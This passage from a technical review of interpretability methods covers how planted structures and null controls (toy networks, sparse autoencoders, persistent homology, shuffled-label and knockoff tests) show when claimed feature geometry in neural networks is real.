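Grande and Meilă also prove a result that could help screen out false loops. If a loop in the reconstruction doesn't correspond to a loop in the underlying shape, every continuous candidate makes zero net turns around it. The converse doesn't hold, because a real loop also goes unexplained if the correct angle is missing from the list of candidates. Researchers still have to decide which loops are significant, and Grande and Meilă rely on domain knowledge and rules of thumb for this.

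### How stray points hide loops and create them

A few outliers can greatly shorten the loop's lifetime. One stray point at the centre of the planted circle connects to every other point when $r$ reaches 1, so the loop disappears at 1 instead of 1.73. With six more stray points, evenly spaced at half the circle's radius, it disappears at about 0.62. If the circle has 1,000 points, these seven stray points make up less than 1% of the data but shorten the loop's lifetime by almost two thirds.

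Stray points can also close a gap. In an arc that covers 300 degrees, such as the reconstruction of a tiled circle with a missing latent, the ends connect only when $r$ reaches 1. The resulting loop is fairly short-lived, ending at 1.73. Two stray points spaced evenly across the gap make the loop appear at 0.35 without changing when it ends, so the open arc looks much more like a closed circle.

A common remedy is distance-to-measure, which scores each location by its root-mean-square distance to several of the nearest data points. A lone point in the middle of a circle of radius 1 has a score near 1, because most of its neighbours are on the circle, so it has no effect at smaller scales. But Mahato and Dhar (2026) point out in *Topological Learning under Sparsity through Huberized Distance Functionals* that this average is also sensitive to outliers. If nine of a location's ten nearest points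 are 0.1 away and the tenth is 1 away, the score rises from 0.1 to 0.33. They argue that such errors can remove true loops and create false ones.

The method replaces the average with a robust version that limits the influence of any single distance. If a share $\alpha$ of the data is outliers, the largest error in the score provably grows at most in proportion to $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. With a further condition on where the outliers lie, the same limit applies to the error in the scales at which loops appear and disappear. The method reportedly recovered the structure of seven planted circles from data with a small share of outliers.

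Even without outliers, persistent homology can identify only some of the shapes in these benchmarks. It can't distinguish between a line segment, a disk, a spiral sheet and a helix, because none of them has a hole, or between a circle and a Möbius strip, because each has one loop. Detecting enclosed cavities as well as loops would separate a sphere and a torus from the rest, but this takes more computation. Detecting loops alone already takes a lot, since 2,000 points form 1.3 billion possible triangles.

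The result of persistent homology also depends on the method that isolated the feature. If a BSF has split a circle between two blocks, with one axis in each, the contributions of either block lie along a line. Persistent homology will then correctly detect no loop in either block, and the researcher will miss the circle.

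## Small trained networks whose feature geometry is known

A small trained network receives planted features as input, but training determines how they are arranged, so the experimenter has to work out their geometry before using the network to test a method. This is difficult, and researchers have sometimes got the geometry wrong.

### Five features in two dimensions

The toy network of Elhage and colleagues compresses a list of feature values $a$ into a lower-dimensional activation and reconstructs it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} W a + b)$. Training minimises the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance. With five features and a two-dimensional activation, if the features are active on most inputs, the network stores the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and does not store the other three. If the features are rarely active, it can store all five,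 in directions 72 degrees apart that point to the vertices of a regular pentagon.

The ReLU makes this possible by removing interference. If only one feature is active, with a value of 1, and all the directions have length 1, multiplying by $W^{\top}W$ gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. A bias of −0.31 brings the neighbours down to zero, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero. The bias also lowers the active feature to 0.69, but making the directions about 20% longer and adjusting the bias can restore it to 1.

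A plot of the average activation for each feature would show a ring, although nobody planted a circular variable. Persistent homology would also detect a loop. For five evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, the loop appears at a scale of 1.18 and disappears at 1.90. The points do form a ring, but it would be a mistake to infer that the network represents an angle.

Individual activations show the difference. When only one feature is active, its value can be anything from 0 to 1, so the activation lies on one of five spokes. A circular variable would also produce activations between the spokes. The order of the features around the ring is arbitrary too. If all five are equally important, the 12 possible orders are equally likely, so two training runs would agree only about one time in twelve.

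### Circles and clusters from correlated words

The pentagon appears when features are independent, but words in real text are correlated. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied how correlations affect the geometry. They first trained the same kind of network, with activations of different widths, on 12 features whose correlations follow a cycle.

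The network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and stored them as pairs of opposite directions when it had six to ten. When it had 12, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. The planted data were the same each time, so a method that reported a circle would be right only about the networks with fewer than six dimensions.

Prieto and colleagues then used text from Wikipedia, with each of 10,000 features recording whether a common word appeared in a passage. The network could use correlations between words to reconstruct them. For example, the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped, so the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". The researchers call this constructive interference. It also allows smaller weights. Storing $d$ features by filtering out interference takes directions of length about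 1, so their squared lengths total about $d$. A projection onto the $m$ directions in which the data vary most needs a total of only $m$. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, therefore favours the projection.

In a network with 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clear clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a ring in calendar order. Applying PCA to the month features in the raw data also produced a ring, so the shape was already in the data.

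Each sample in the planted circles of earlier sections had a single angle, but with this ring, a passage can mention several months, and its activation then contains the sum of their directions. If it mentions all twelve, their effects on a word such as "Christmas" nearly cancel.

Some of the planted words had almost no representation of their own. When "Beatles" appeared in real passages, the network reconstructed it fairly well (an $R^2$ above 0.5), but when it was the only word in the input, the $R^2$ was close to zero. The network was inferring the word from the words that usually appear with it. A probe could probably detect "Beatles" in the same way, so its success would be little evidence of how the network stores the word itself. In a network with 800 dimensions, only 4,595 of the 10,000 words met the 0.5 threshold for being represented. An SAE that found no latents for the rest might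 be describing the network correctly.

A ring can also arise because the task requires an angle. In modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, small networks represent each number by sines and cosines. Each pair of numbers occurred only once in the data, so correlation can't explain this ring. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94% when Prieto and colleagues kept only the directions for these sines and cosines, and to 3% when they instead removed those directions.

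They suggest checking whether a shape matches the features' co-occurrence and, if it doesn't, treating the shape as a sign that the network represents an underlying value. But the pentagon is a counterexample, since its features have no co-occurrence pattern and don't encode an angle. The removal experiment is stronger evidence because it tests whether the network uses the supposed values.

### How symmetry produces circles

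Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why the months form a circle. They study word embeddings, which assign each word a vector based on how often it appears near other words. If $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ appear together, the embeddings depend on a matrix with entries

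$$M_{ij} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j} .$$

Training finds the eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues. For months, the entry depends mainly on how far apart the two months are, so January and March have roughly the same value as June and August. Moving every month forward by one therefore leaves the matrix almost unchanged. The eigenvectors of a matrix with this symmetry are sine and cosine waves, so a month at angle $\theta$ in the year has the coordinates

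$$(a_1\cos\theta,\; a_1\sin\theta,\; a_2\cos 2\theta,\; a_2\sin 2\theta,\; \dots) .$$

The first pair forms a circle. The later pairs have smaller amplitudes and add ripples. In Wikipedia, co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with distance in time, which makes $a_n$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2\pi^2 n^2}$, where $\sigma$ measures how slowly it falls. For many evenly spaced words, the circle then contains at most about 61% of the variance, however slow the decline. A two-dimensional plot can therefore show an almost perfect circle while omitting more than a third of the shape. Historical years have a beginning and an end, so they form an open, rippled curve instead. (The "phantom oscillations" described in the first section have the same mathematical origin.)

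The months still formed a circle in the correct order after Karkada and colleagues deleted all the co-occurrences between months. They used a vocabulary of 25,000 words and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, and left the ambiguous word "May" out of the plot. The circle remained because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", for example, while "beach" appears more often with "August". The eigenvalues for the yearly cycle grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion changes only the 144 entries between months. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but number words such as "seven" were not.

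If other features vary with the seasons, twelve planted month features can form a ring even if no two months ever occur together. An experimenter therefore can't control the geometry of the month features just by choosing their correlations with each other.

### When an SAE finds pairs of features

In these toy networks, the experimenter can read the features' directions from $W$, but an SAE receives only the activations. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where this matters. The experimenters planted two pairs of features, which we can think of as two colours and two shapes, and every input had exactly one colour and one shape. The two-dimensional network stored the colours in opposite directions along one axis and the shapes in opposite directions along the other.

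SAEs with an L1 penalty mostly learned the diagonals between the axes. Each latent stood for a combination, such as "red circle", instead of a single feature. Changing the learning rate and the L1 strength over two orders of magnitude did not reliably help. A penalty on the cosines between latents did not reliably help either, because the four diagonals have the same angles between them as the four planted directions.

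The L1 penalty explains part of this result, much as it explains absorption. We can compare the average L1 cost of the two sets of latents, assuming exact reconstruction, directions of length 1 and strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| Inputs | Planted directions | Diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Pairs with independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 25% pairs with independent strengths, 75% single features | 0.63 | 0.77 |

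The diagonals give a lower loss whenever every input contains a pair. In the bottom row, most inputs contain only one feature, and the planted directions give a lower loss. Anders and colleagues also tested this case, and the SAEs found the planted features more often, but still not reliably. By this calculation, an SAE that learned the diagonals here had failed to minimise its loss. Demian Till, whose earlier argument had prompted the study, noted in a comment that even in the first experiment, the SAEs often failed to find the best solution for their training objective.

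Other commenters questioned whether learning the diagonals was an error. When the two strengths are equal, every activation lies on a diagonal. Four unrelated features that each appear alone could produce the same activations, so no method that uses only the activations could determine which set the experimenter had planted. Anders and colleagues replied that researchers want the features underlying the data, and that combinations would be harder to untangle in a language model. Both points are reasonable, but the experiment with pairs of equal strength doesn't show a failure specific to SAEs.

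### Belief states of a hidden process

For some prediction tasks, a geometry can be derived from theory before training starts. A hidden Markov model generates a sequence of symbols by moving at random between hidden states and emitting a symbol at each step. To predict the sequence as well as possible, an observer must track the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. These probabilities are called the belief state.

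One example process emits a 0, a 1 and a random bit, then repeats. Before seeing any symbols, an observer considers the three positions in the cycle equally likely. If the observer sees a 1, there is a 2/3 chance that the random bit comes next and a 1/3 chance that the 0 does. If another 1 follows, the observer knows that the next symbol is 0. Because the process has three hidden states, each belief about the current state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty.

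Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether a transformer learns this geometry. They chose a process whose possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle and trained a transformer to predict its next symbol. They then used linear regression to map the transformer's 64-dimensional activations to the correct beliefs. The map reproduced the fractal, including on the 80% of inputs held out of the regression.

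The fractal became clearer as training progressed. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle, so the regression had not simply imposed the expected shape on the data. But they had found the fractal by giving the regression the correct belief for every input. The result is therefore evidence that the geometry was present in the activations, but it doesn't show that a method without labels would have found it.

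Whether a method should find the geometry also depends on which layers it examines. In another process, two random bits precede a third bit that depends on whether they differ. It has 36 possible beliefs, and many of them lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. The last layer did not represent this geometry, so a method that found no such shape there would have been correct. The activations of all layers together did represent it. Distances between the represented beliefs closely matched the true distances ($R^2 = 0.95$), but they matched the differences in next-symbol predictions much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$).

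Later work used hidden Markov models to test other methods. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states and varied how much each symbol revealed about the state. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.78 as the symbols became less informative. But probes on an untrained transformer did about as well, and probes on the last four symbols did as well or better. Recent symbols nearly determine the belief in these processes, so a probe may be able to calculate it even if the network hasn't. The fractal probably depends on finer details of the history, which may be why training made a visible difference in that experiment.

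X also tested a method that sorts the activations into four clusters without using labels, then counts how often the network moves from one cluster to another. X used labels only to pair each cluster with a hidden state, then compared the counts with the planted transition probabilities. The scores below are average divergences from those probabilities, so 0 is a perfect match.

| Information in the symbols | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled clusters |
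|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Low | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

Training clearly improved recovery only in the middle row. In the top row, the symbols reveal so much about the states that even an untrained network separates them. In the bottom row, the clusters are no better than shuffled ones, although the transformer predicts the symbols almost as well as possible. Adding an SAE did not improve recovery, but X tried only one small SAE with brief training, so this is weak evidence about SAEs in general.

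Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, had more success with SAEs on a harder problem, in which five independent hidden processes jointly determined each symbol from a vocabulary of 432. The method grouped SAE latents whose directions lay near a common low-dimensional subspace, then fitted triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts to each group's contribution. It found all five processes and the correct number of corners for each. It located points on these shapes less accurately, with the recovered coordinates explaining an average of 61% of the variance in the true beliefs.

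### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which splits the weights into components that add up to the original network. It trains the components so that as few as possible are needed to reproduce the output on each input, and so that each one is simple, meaning its matrices have low rank.

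Braun and colleagues tested APD on the toy network of Elhage and colleagues. If only feature $c$ is active, the network uses only column $c$ of $W$, and setting the other columns to zero barely changes the output. They therefore took the correct decomposition to be one component per feature, each containing only that feature's column. For each column of $W$, their recovery score finds the component whose corresponding column is closest, then compares the two columns' directions and lengths.

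*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduces a successor, SPD. It breaks each matrix into rank-one pieces and learns to predict which pieces a given input needs. During training, it shrinks the others by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. The two methods scored as follows.

| Toy network | Method | Mean cosine | Mean length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
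| 5 features, 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

In two dimensions, the high cosines are weaker evidence than they seem. SPD used 20 pieces on the smaller network, and the best of 20 random directions in a plane would have an average cosine of about 0.98. SPD also left 15 of the pieces almost empty and put one column in each of the other five, which is better evidence. In ten dimensions, the best of even 200 random directions would typically reach only about 0.76, so the high cosines there are convincing by themselves.

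The length ratios show that APD's components were up to 11% too short. Since all the components have to add up to $W$, the missing part of each column must lie in other components. APD also worked only within a narrow range of settings.

Bushnaq and colleagues added a harder test by inserting an identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged, in the middle of the smaller network. Every input uses the whole matrix, so splitting it by feature would be wrong. SPD found five pieces for the features and two for the identity matrix, the fewest that can add up to it. APD failed on this network.

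### A disputed ground truth

Braun and colleagues also wanted to test APD on a network that computes more functions than it has neurons, so they trained one with 50 ReLU neurons on 100 sparse inputs, with the target $a_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(a_i)$ for each input. The network reached a lower loss than it would have if it had used one neuron for each of 50 inputs and ignored the other 50. It therefore seemed to compute all 100 functions by sharing neurons, which researchers call computation in superposition. Braun and colleagues cautiously called it "compressed computation" instead.

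APD and SPD both found 100 components in the matrix that feeds the neurons, one per input. APD also split the matrix that carries the neurons' output into 100 components, while SPD found 50 pieces in it that acted together as a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure which answer to expect, but they favoured SPD's, partly because it reproduced the network's computations more closely. When they increased the penalty for using many pieces, SPD also split this matrix into roughly one piece per input. The test therefore relied partly on SPD's own output to determine the correct answer.

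Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, challenged the interpretation of the network itself. The network embeds its 100 inputs as random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and a connection carries them past the neurons directly to the output. The directions overlap slightly, so this connection adds a little of every input to every output. To correct for it, the neurons have to learn

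$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a) + M a ,$$

where $M$ is a matrix of small random numbers that nobody meant to include in the task.

When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with $M$ quickly lost its advantage when training continued without $M$. The advantage grew with the size of $M$'s entries up to a standard deviation of about 0.03. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions have overlaps of almost exactly this size, so the original design happened to include about the useful amount of noise. Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain the trained network. Weights they constructed from $M$ alone beat the simple solution but did not match the trained network's loss, which is one reason their title includes the word "probably".

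The 100 components in the input matrix don't show whether the neurons are computing 100 ReLUs or correcting for $M$. When one input is active, the network uses only that input's weights, so there is reason to expect APD and SPD to find one component per input in either case.

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the connection, so that $M$ was zero, and changed the loss. With the usual squared error, the network learned only 50 of the 100 functions. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. Every exponent they tried above 2 had a similar effect.

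The exponent in the loss affects whether a network spreads its error across all the functions. Suppose a network can either compute half the functions perfectly and miss the others by an error of $e$, or miss all of them by a smaller error $\delta$. Squared error favours the second option only if $\delta$ is below $0.71e$, while the fourth power favours it up to $0.84e$. The planted inputs and target functions were the same under both losses, but the choice of loss determined whether half of the functions appeared in the network at all.

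Each input strongly activates five to seven of the new network's 50 neurons, and these neurons form its code. Each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 inputs. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim placed one input's neuron values on another input's neurons, the largest output always belonged to the second input, so the choice of neurons identifies the input.

They also rebuilt most of the network's performance from the codes and three numbers: one weight for neurons in the code, another for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained one, while the solution that ignores half the functions had about 28 times the trained network's loss. This is much stronger evidence of computation in superposition than a low loss alone, although some details of the weights remain unexplained. Heimersheim is also an author of both the APD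 paper and the critique, so this line of work still needs independent checks. The two researchers plan to test APD and SPD on the new network but haven't yet reported results.

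## Controls in which the structure is absent or unused

A test with planted circles shows how often a method misses them, but not how often it reports circles that aren't there. Such false reports matter most when real structure is rare. Suppose 5% of the groups of latents in a network represent a circle, and a method detects 90% of these circles but also reports one in 10% of the other groups. Only 32% of its reports are then correct. Detecting every circle would raise this to only 34%, while cutting the false reports to 1% of the other groups would raise it to 83%.

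Measuring how often a method reports structure that is absent requires data without that structure, called a null. Real activations have uneven variance, correlated features and other ordinary properties that can look like geometry, so a good null keeps these properties and removes only the structure in question.

| Null | Preserves | Destroys | A result that beats it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
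| Random vectors | Number of points and dimensions, sometimes lengths | All relations between points | Effects of high dimension or few points |
| Shuffled labels | The whole cloud of points | The match between labels and points | A chance match between labels and positions |
| Matched covariance | Variances and correlations | Other shape, or any link to a label | Effects of correlation alone |
| Randomised trees | The spread of points over levels | Which child belongs to which parent | Effects of level alone |

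An untrained network can also serve as a null, since it keeps the inputs and the architecture but removes the learning.

### Random vectors and hierarchies

Random vectors show which patterns arise from high dimensionality alone. *Context Is King* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Park and colleagues that language models arrange categories as simplices (triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts) and related shapes. But in 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma-2-2B, random vectors of length 1 lie about 1.41 apart, with a typical variation of 1%. Any four therefore form a nearly regular tetrahedron, whether or not they stand for related categories.

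Right angles between parents and children have the same problem. Suppose a researcher estimates a direction for "animal" by averaging the vectors of 100 animal words, and one for "bird" by averaging the 20 of those words that name birds. If the vectors are random and have length 1, the dot product of the two averages $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ is about 1/100, because only the 20 shared words contribute to it. The dot product of the animal average with itself is also about 1/100, so

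$$\bar a \cdot (\bar b - \bar a) \approx \frac{1}{100} - \frac{1}{100} = 0 .$$

The step from parent to child is therefore perpendicular to the parent, even though the words have nothing in common. Real word vectors would give a similar result if we picked the 20 "birds" at random, because the average of a random subset differs from the average of the whole set only by chance.

This calculation shows that the right angle is poor evidence of a hierarchy, but the hierarchy could still be real, because a real one could have the same angles. A better test uses words left out of the averages. If bird words share a component that makes up 10% of each word's squared length, the average of ten birds has a cosine of about 0.23 with an eleventh bird. With random vectors, that cosine is about 0, give or take 0.02. Park and colleagues' claim is more credible the more it rests on tests of this kind rather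 than on angles.

Beating random vectors may not be enough to show that a structure is present, either. David and Fomin described a cycle of arbitrary words in a language model's prompt and applied persistent homology to the resulting activations. The main loop was 8 to 11 times as persistent as the longest-lived loop in the same number of random points. When the prompt described a tree instead, the ratio was 2.0 in Gemma-31B but 4.7 in Qwen-27B. A tree has no loop, so the Qwen result suggests that activations can score well above random points without having the shape the test looks for.

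### How PCA turns a drift into an arch

Some false shapes come from the way researchers plot the data. Take a random walk, in which each point equals the previous one plus a random step in a high-dimensional space. The walk has no cycle and no preferred direction. If it has many steps, and $t$ runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, the $k$-th principal component follows a cosine wave and accounts for a fixed share of the variance:

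$$\text{component } k \propto \cos(\pi k t), \qquad \text{share of variance} = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2} .$$

The first two components hold 61% and 15% of the variance. Plotting one against the other gives an arch, because $\cos 2\pi t = 2\cos^2 \pi t - 1$, which is a parabola in $\cos \pi t$. Plotted against time, each later component is a wave with a higher frequency than the one before. These waves are the "phantom oscillations" described earlier. A researcher could mistake the arch for part of a circle and the waves for periodic features.

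Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal when an arch comes from a random walk rather than planted structure. Neighbouring points on the walk are close together, so their true order fits the arch better than a shuffled order does. A better null is a set of random walks with the same number of points and similar step sizes, which also produce arches.

A researcher can also test whether the shape closes by dividing the distance between its two ends by the length of one step. This ratio is about 3.3 for a random walk of 12 points and 1 for an evenly spaced ring. David and Fomin use a similar ratio. For arbitrary words in a numbered list, Gemma-31B's activations had a ratio of 2.7, which fell to 1.06 when the prompt added that the last item leads back to the first. Naming the two end items together was not enough to close the ring. With weekdays, the ratio was 2.09 for a plain list, 2.19 when the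 prompt named both ends without connecting them, and 1.09 when it connected them.

### Shuffled labels in a narrow cone

Language-model activations often share a large common component, so they all point in roughly the same direction. This can make any set of points look related. David and Fomin faced this problem when they told models that the only valid order of the weekdays was a scrambled one, to test whether the activations would follow the new order or the usual one. In Gemma-31B, neighbors in the new order had an average cosine similarity of 0.986, compared with 0.979 for neighbors in the usual order.

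They subtracted the average activation to remove the common component, then computed the rank correlation between the distances among the seven days and the distances on a ring with the days placed in a given order. Over ten scrambled orders, the correlation averaged 0.87 for the scrambled order and −0.03 for the usual order.

The null test keeps the same seven activations but shuffles which day is assigned to each, 2,000 times per scrambled order. This preserves the cone, the lengths and all the angles. The real correlation was higher than the shuffled ones in all ten scrambled orders, for weekdays and four other sets of words, in both of the large models tested most closely.

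The number of points limits how strong this evidence can be. A ring looks the same after rotation or reflection, so 14 of the 5,040 possible orders of seven days describe the same ring. Even a perfect ring of seven days can't have a p-value below 14/5,040, or 0.3%, under this null. With 12 points, the limit is about 5 in 100 million. With five points, it is 10/120, or 8.3%, so the pentagon in the previous section can't pass the usual 5% test, however regular it is.

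David and Fomin found that about 15 of 2,000 shuffles matched the real weekday correlation in the weakest cases. They attribute this mainly to symmetry, but symmetry should account for only about six of the matches. The others must be different orders that fit about as well, which they also mention.

Beating shuffled labels shows that the positions match the proposed order, but not that they form a ring. The distances between seven evenly spaced points on a straight line would have a rank correlation of 0.62 with the distances on a ring, so the closure ratio is also necessary.

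### Matched covariance and knockoffs

A matched-covariance null controls for structure that correlations alone can explain. For example, points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 have the same covariance as a round Gaussian cloud with a variance of 0.5 in each direction, so PCA assigns them the same components. But 22% of the cloud lies within 0.5 of the centre, while none of the circle does. If a method reports a ring in both, it is responding to the variance, not the shape.

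*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies the same idea to a problem noted earlier, that some of an SAE's thousands of latents will correlate with almost any property by chance. It uses Model-X knockoffs, artificial copies of the latents that have the same correlations with one another, and with the other latents, as the originals do. The method generates the copies without the labels, so they contain no extra information about the property.

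The test used 4,096 film-review sentences with labels for positive or negative sentiment, and the 512 most active of 32,768 latents from an SAE for Pythia-70M. Enkhbayar trained a classifier on the latents and their knockoffs together. Each latent $j$ then received the score

$$W_j = \lvert \beta_j \rvert - \lvert \tilde\beta_j \rvert ,$$

where $\beta_j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ are the classifier's weights for the latent and its knockoff. If a latent adds no information about sentiment, its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of scores below $-t$ therefore estimates how many of the scores above $t$ arose by chance. The method selects every latent above the smallest $t$ for which

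$$\frac{1 + \text{number of scores at or below } -t}{\text{number of scores at or above } t} \le 0.1 .$$

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed it. At most 11 can have scored below −0.158, or the ratio would have exceeded 0.1.

In theory, this keeps the average share of false selections over repeated experiments at or below 10%. The guarantee depends on the knockoffs matching the full distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar's knockoffs follow a Gaussian distribution fitted to the latents' covariance, but latent values are never negative and often zero. For example, one of the top ten latents was active on only 5% of the sentences. The true error rate could therefore differ from 10%. The experiment can't measure that rate because nobody planted the relevant latents, but researchers could measure it by running the method on synthetic activations with known features.

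Enkhbayar's knockoff results don't establish the conclusion that about 75% of the examined latents are noise or spurious correlations. Knockoffs limit false selections but not misses. They also test whether a latent adds information beyond all the others. If two latents always fire together in the same proportion, neither does, so both count as irrelevant even if they track sentiment perfectly. Splitting a feature among several latents could have a similar effect.

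The paper also cites the gap between the selected and rejected scores, whose average sizes differ by a factor of 5.4. Part of this gap is automatic, because the selection used the same scores. Selecting the top quarter of Gaussian noise would give a factor of 2.0.

If the Gaussian approximation holds, a selected latent is associated with the sentiment labels beyond what its correlations with other latents explain. The test does not show whether Pythia uses the latent, because it never changes the network's activations.

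### Randomised trees

A planted tree needs null controls that distinguish its levels from its branches. Kim, Kim and Jang (2026) built a planted tree in *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* to check the tests they later applied to vision-language models. These models use hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, as the number of nodes in a tree does with depth. General concepts should lie near the centre and specific ones farther out.

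The planted tree had 5,461 nodes, with four children per parent and six levels below the root. Nodes on deeper levels lay farther from the centre, and each child lay within its parent's range of angles. Kim and colleagues then shuffled one coordinate at a time:

- Shuffling the distances from the centre cut the share of children farther out than their parents from 100% to 50%. The correlation between depth and distance fell from 1 to about 0.
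- Shuffling the angles removed the tendency of children to lie within their own parent's range. The excess over randomly paired nodes fell from 0.996 to 0.

The tests therefore responded to both parts of the planted structure, and each response disappeared when that part was gone.

When all the positions were kept but the children were assigned to random parents, the child was still farther out than the parent in 80% of the false pairs. This figure follows from the shape of the tree. Each false pair combines the child from one randomly chosen parent-child link with the parent from another. The two links come from the same level 60% of the time, because most of the nodes are near the bottom, and the child is then always farther out. In half of the remaining 40%, the child comes from the deeper link and is also farther out, which adds 20%. Even a perfect tree of this shape can therefore beat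 random pairing by only 20 percentage points.

Random pairing is valuable because the raw percentage can make a hierarchy look much stronger than it is. In one training run of a model called MERU, 85% of specific categories lay farther out than their actual parents, but 83% lay farther out than randomly assigned ones.

The same null can also hide a hierarchy. In a tree with only two levels, if every child lies farther out than every parent, the true pairs and the random pairs both score 100%. The gap is then zero, even though distance from the centre identifies the level perfectly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They measured the test's sensitivity by planting gaps of different sizes among 100 categories with 20 parents. The test detected a gap 80% of the time only when the gap reached about 13.5 points. When no gap was planted, the test still reported one in 1.6% of trials at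 the noise level they chose and in up to 7.6% at other levels. The largest gap in the models' public releases was about 5 points, so the test could easily have missed a weak hierarchy.

### Latents that match a feature but never fire for it

All of these nulls test whether structure is present. But a network may contain structure that it doesn't use, and a latent may match a feature's direction but never fire for it, as in the experiment cited earlier from Bal (2026), *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. Bal used the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, which compressed 32 features into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with its direction.

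For each feature, Bal then tested the best-matching latent in three ways:

1. Activate only that feature, and record how often the latent fires.
2. Set the latent to zero, and compare the drop in the network's output for that feature with the average change in its other outputs.
3. Leave the feature off, force the latent on, and measure whether the output for the feature rises.

An SAE with four active latents recovered all 22 features, but two of the matching latents never fired for their features. Another SAE had 13 active latents, far more than the roughly one represented feature active on a typical input. It recovered 18 features, but the matching latents for three of them never fired. Removing a latent that is already at zero has no effect, so Bal calls these matches causally inert.

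The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, that up to 77% of recovered features were inert, based on an earlier run in which 17 of the 22 matching latents never fired. (Shi and colleagues' figure of 17, mentioned earlier, has the same source.) But most of those 17 had not met the recovery threshold. SAEs with this setting recovered only about 11% of the features in the earlier experiments, or two or three of the 22, and Bal names just one inert match above 0.90. The later rates of 9% and 17% are therefore better estimates. However, they rest on one training run per SAE, and results can vary a lot between runs, as the jump from two or three recovered features to 18 shows.

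All five inert matches had the same cause. The network stored features 1 and 8 in opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.9998, and one latent was the best match for both. That latent fired on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8. This is the problem with absolute cosines described earlier, and keeping the sign would have excluded all five matches.

Other latents in the SAE must have reconstructed most of the two features whose best matches were inert. Each feature was active on 5% of inputs, with a value spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the feature directions have a length of about 1, losing both features would add about 0.033 to the average squared error. SAEs with four active latents had a total error of only 0.011 in Bal's earlier experiments. The audit missed the other latents because it tested only the best match for each feature.

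Pushing the shared latent in the negative direction raised the output for feature 8 by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. The latent was useless for detecting feature 8, but its direction was very effective for controlling it. This is unsurprising because the network reads feature 8 from that direction whether or not the latent fires. A successful edit supports a claim about the direction, but showing that the latent detects the feature requires evidence that it fires when the feature is present.

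Edits to activations also need a control. David and Fomin replaced a model's activation for one weekday with its activation for another, and the model then always gave the day after the substituted one. Substituting a random vector of the same length produced that answer only 14% of the time, which is chance for seven days. The random vector matches the original edit in size and location but not in content, so this control rules out the possibility that any large disturbance would have the same effect.

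### Signals that a network uses, ignores or lacks

The most complete control plants the same signal in three conditions. Cao and Wang (2026), in *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*, study how T5, a language model, converts sentences into logical forms. For "John loves Mary", the model has to identify John as the one who loves and Mary as the one he loves. Cao and Wang ask whether the network represents these roles and uses them to produce its output. Their procedure gives one of four verdicts:

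| Verdict | Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-use | A readable signal, and edits that beat matched controls and pass validity checks | The network represents the signal and uses it, as far as the tests can tell |
| Present-only | A readable signal, but too little evidence from edits | The signal is present, but its use remains unproven |
| Unsupported | Weak or unstable evidence of the signal | The tests found no support, but the signal may still exist |
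| Undetermined | Incomplete or conflicting evidence | None |

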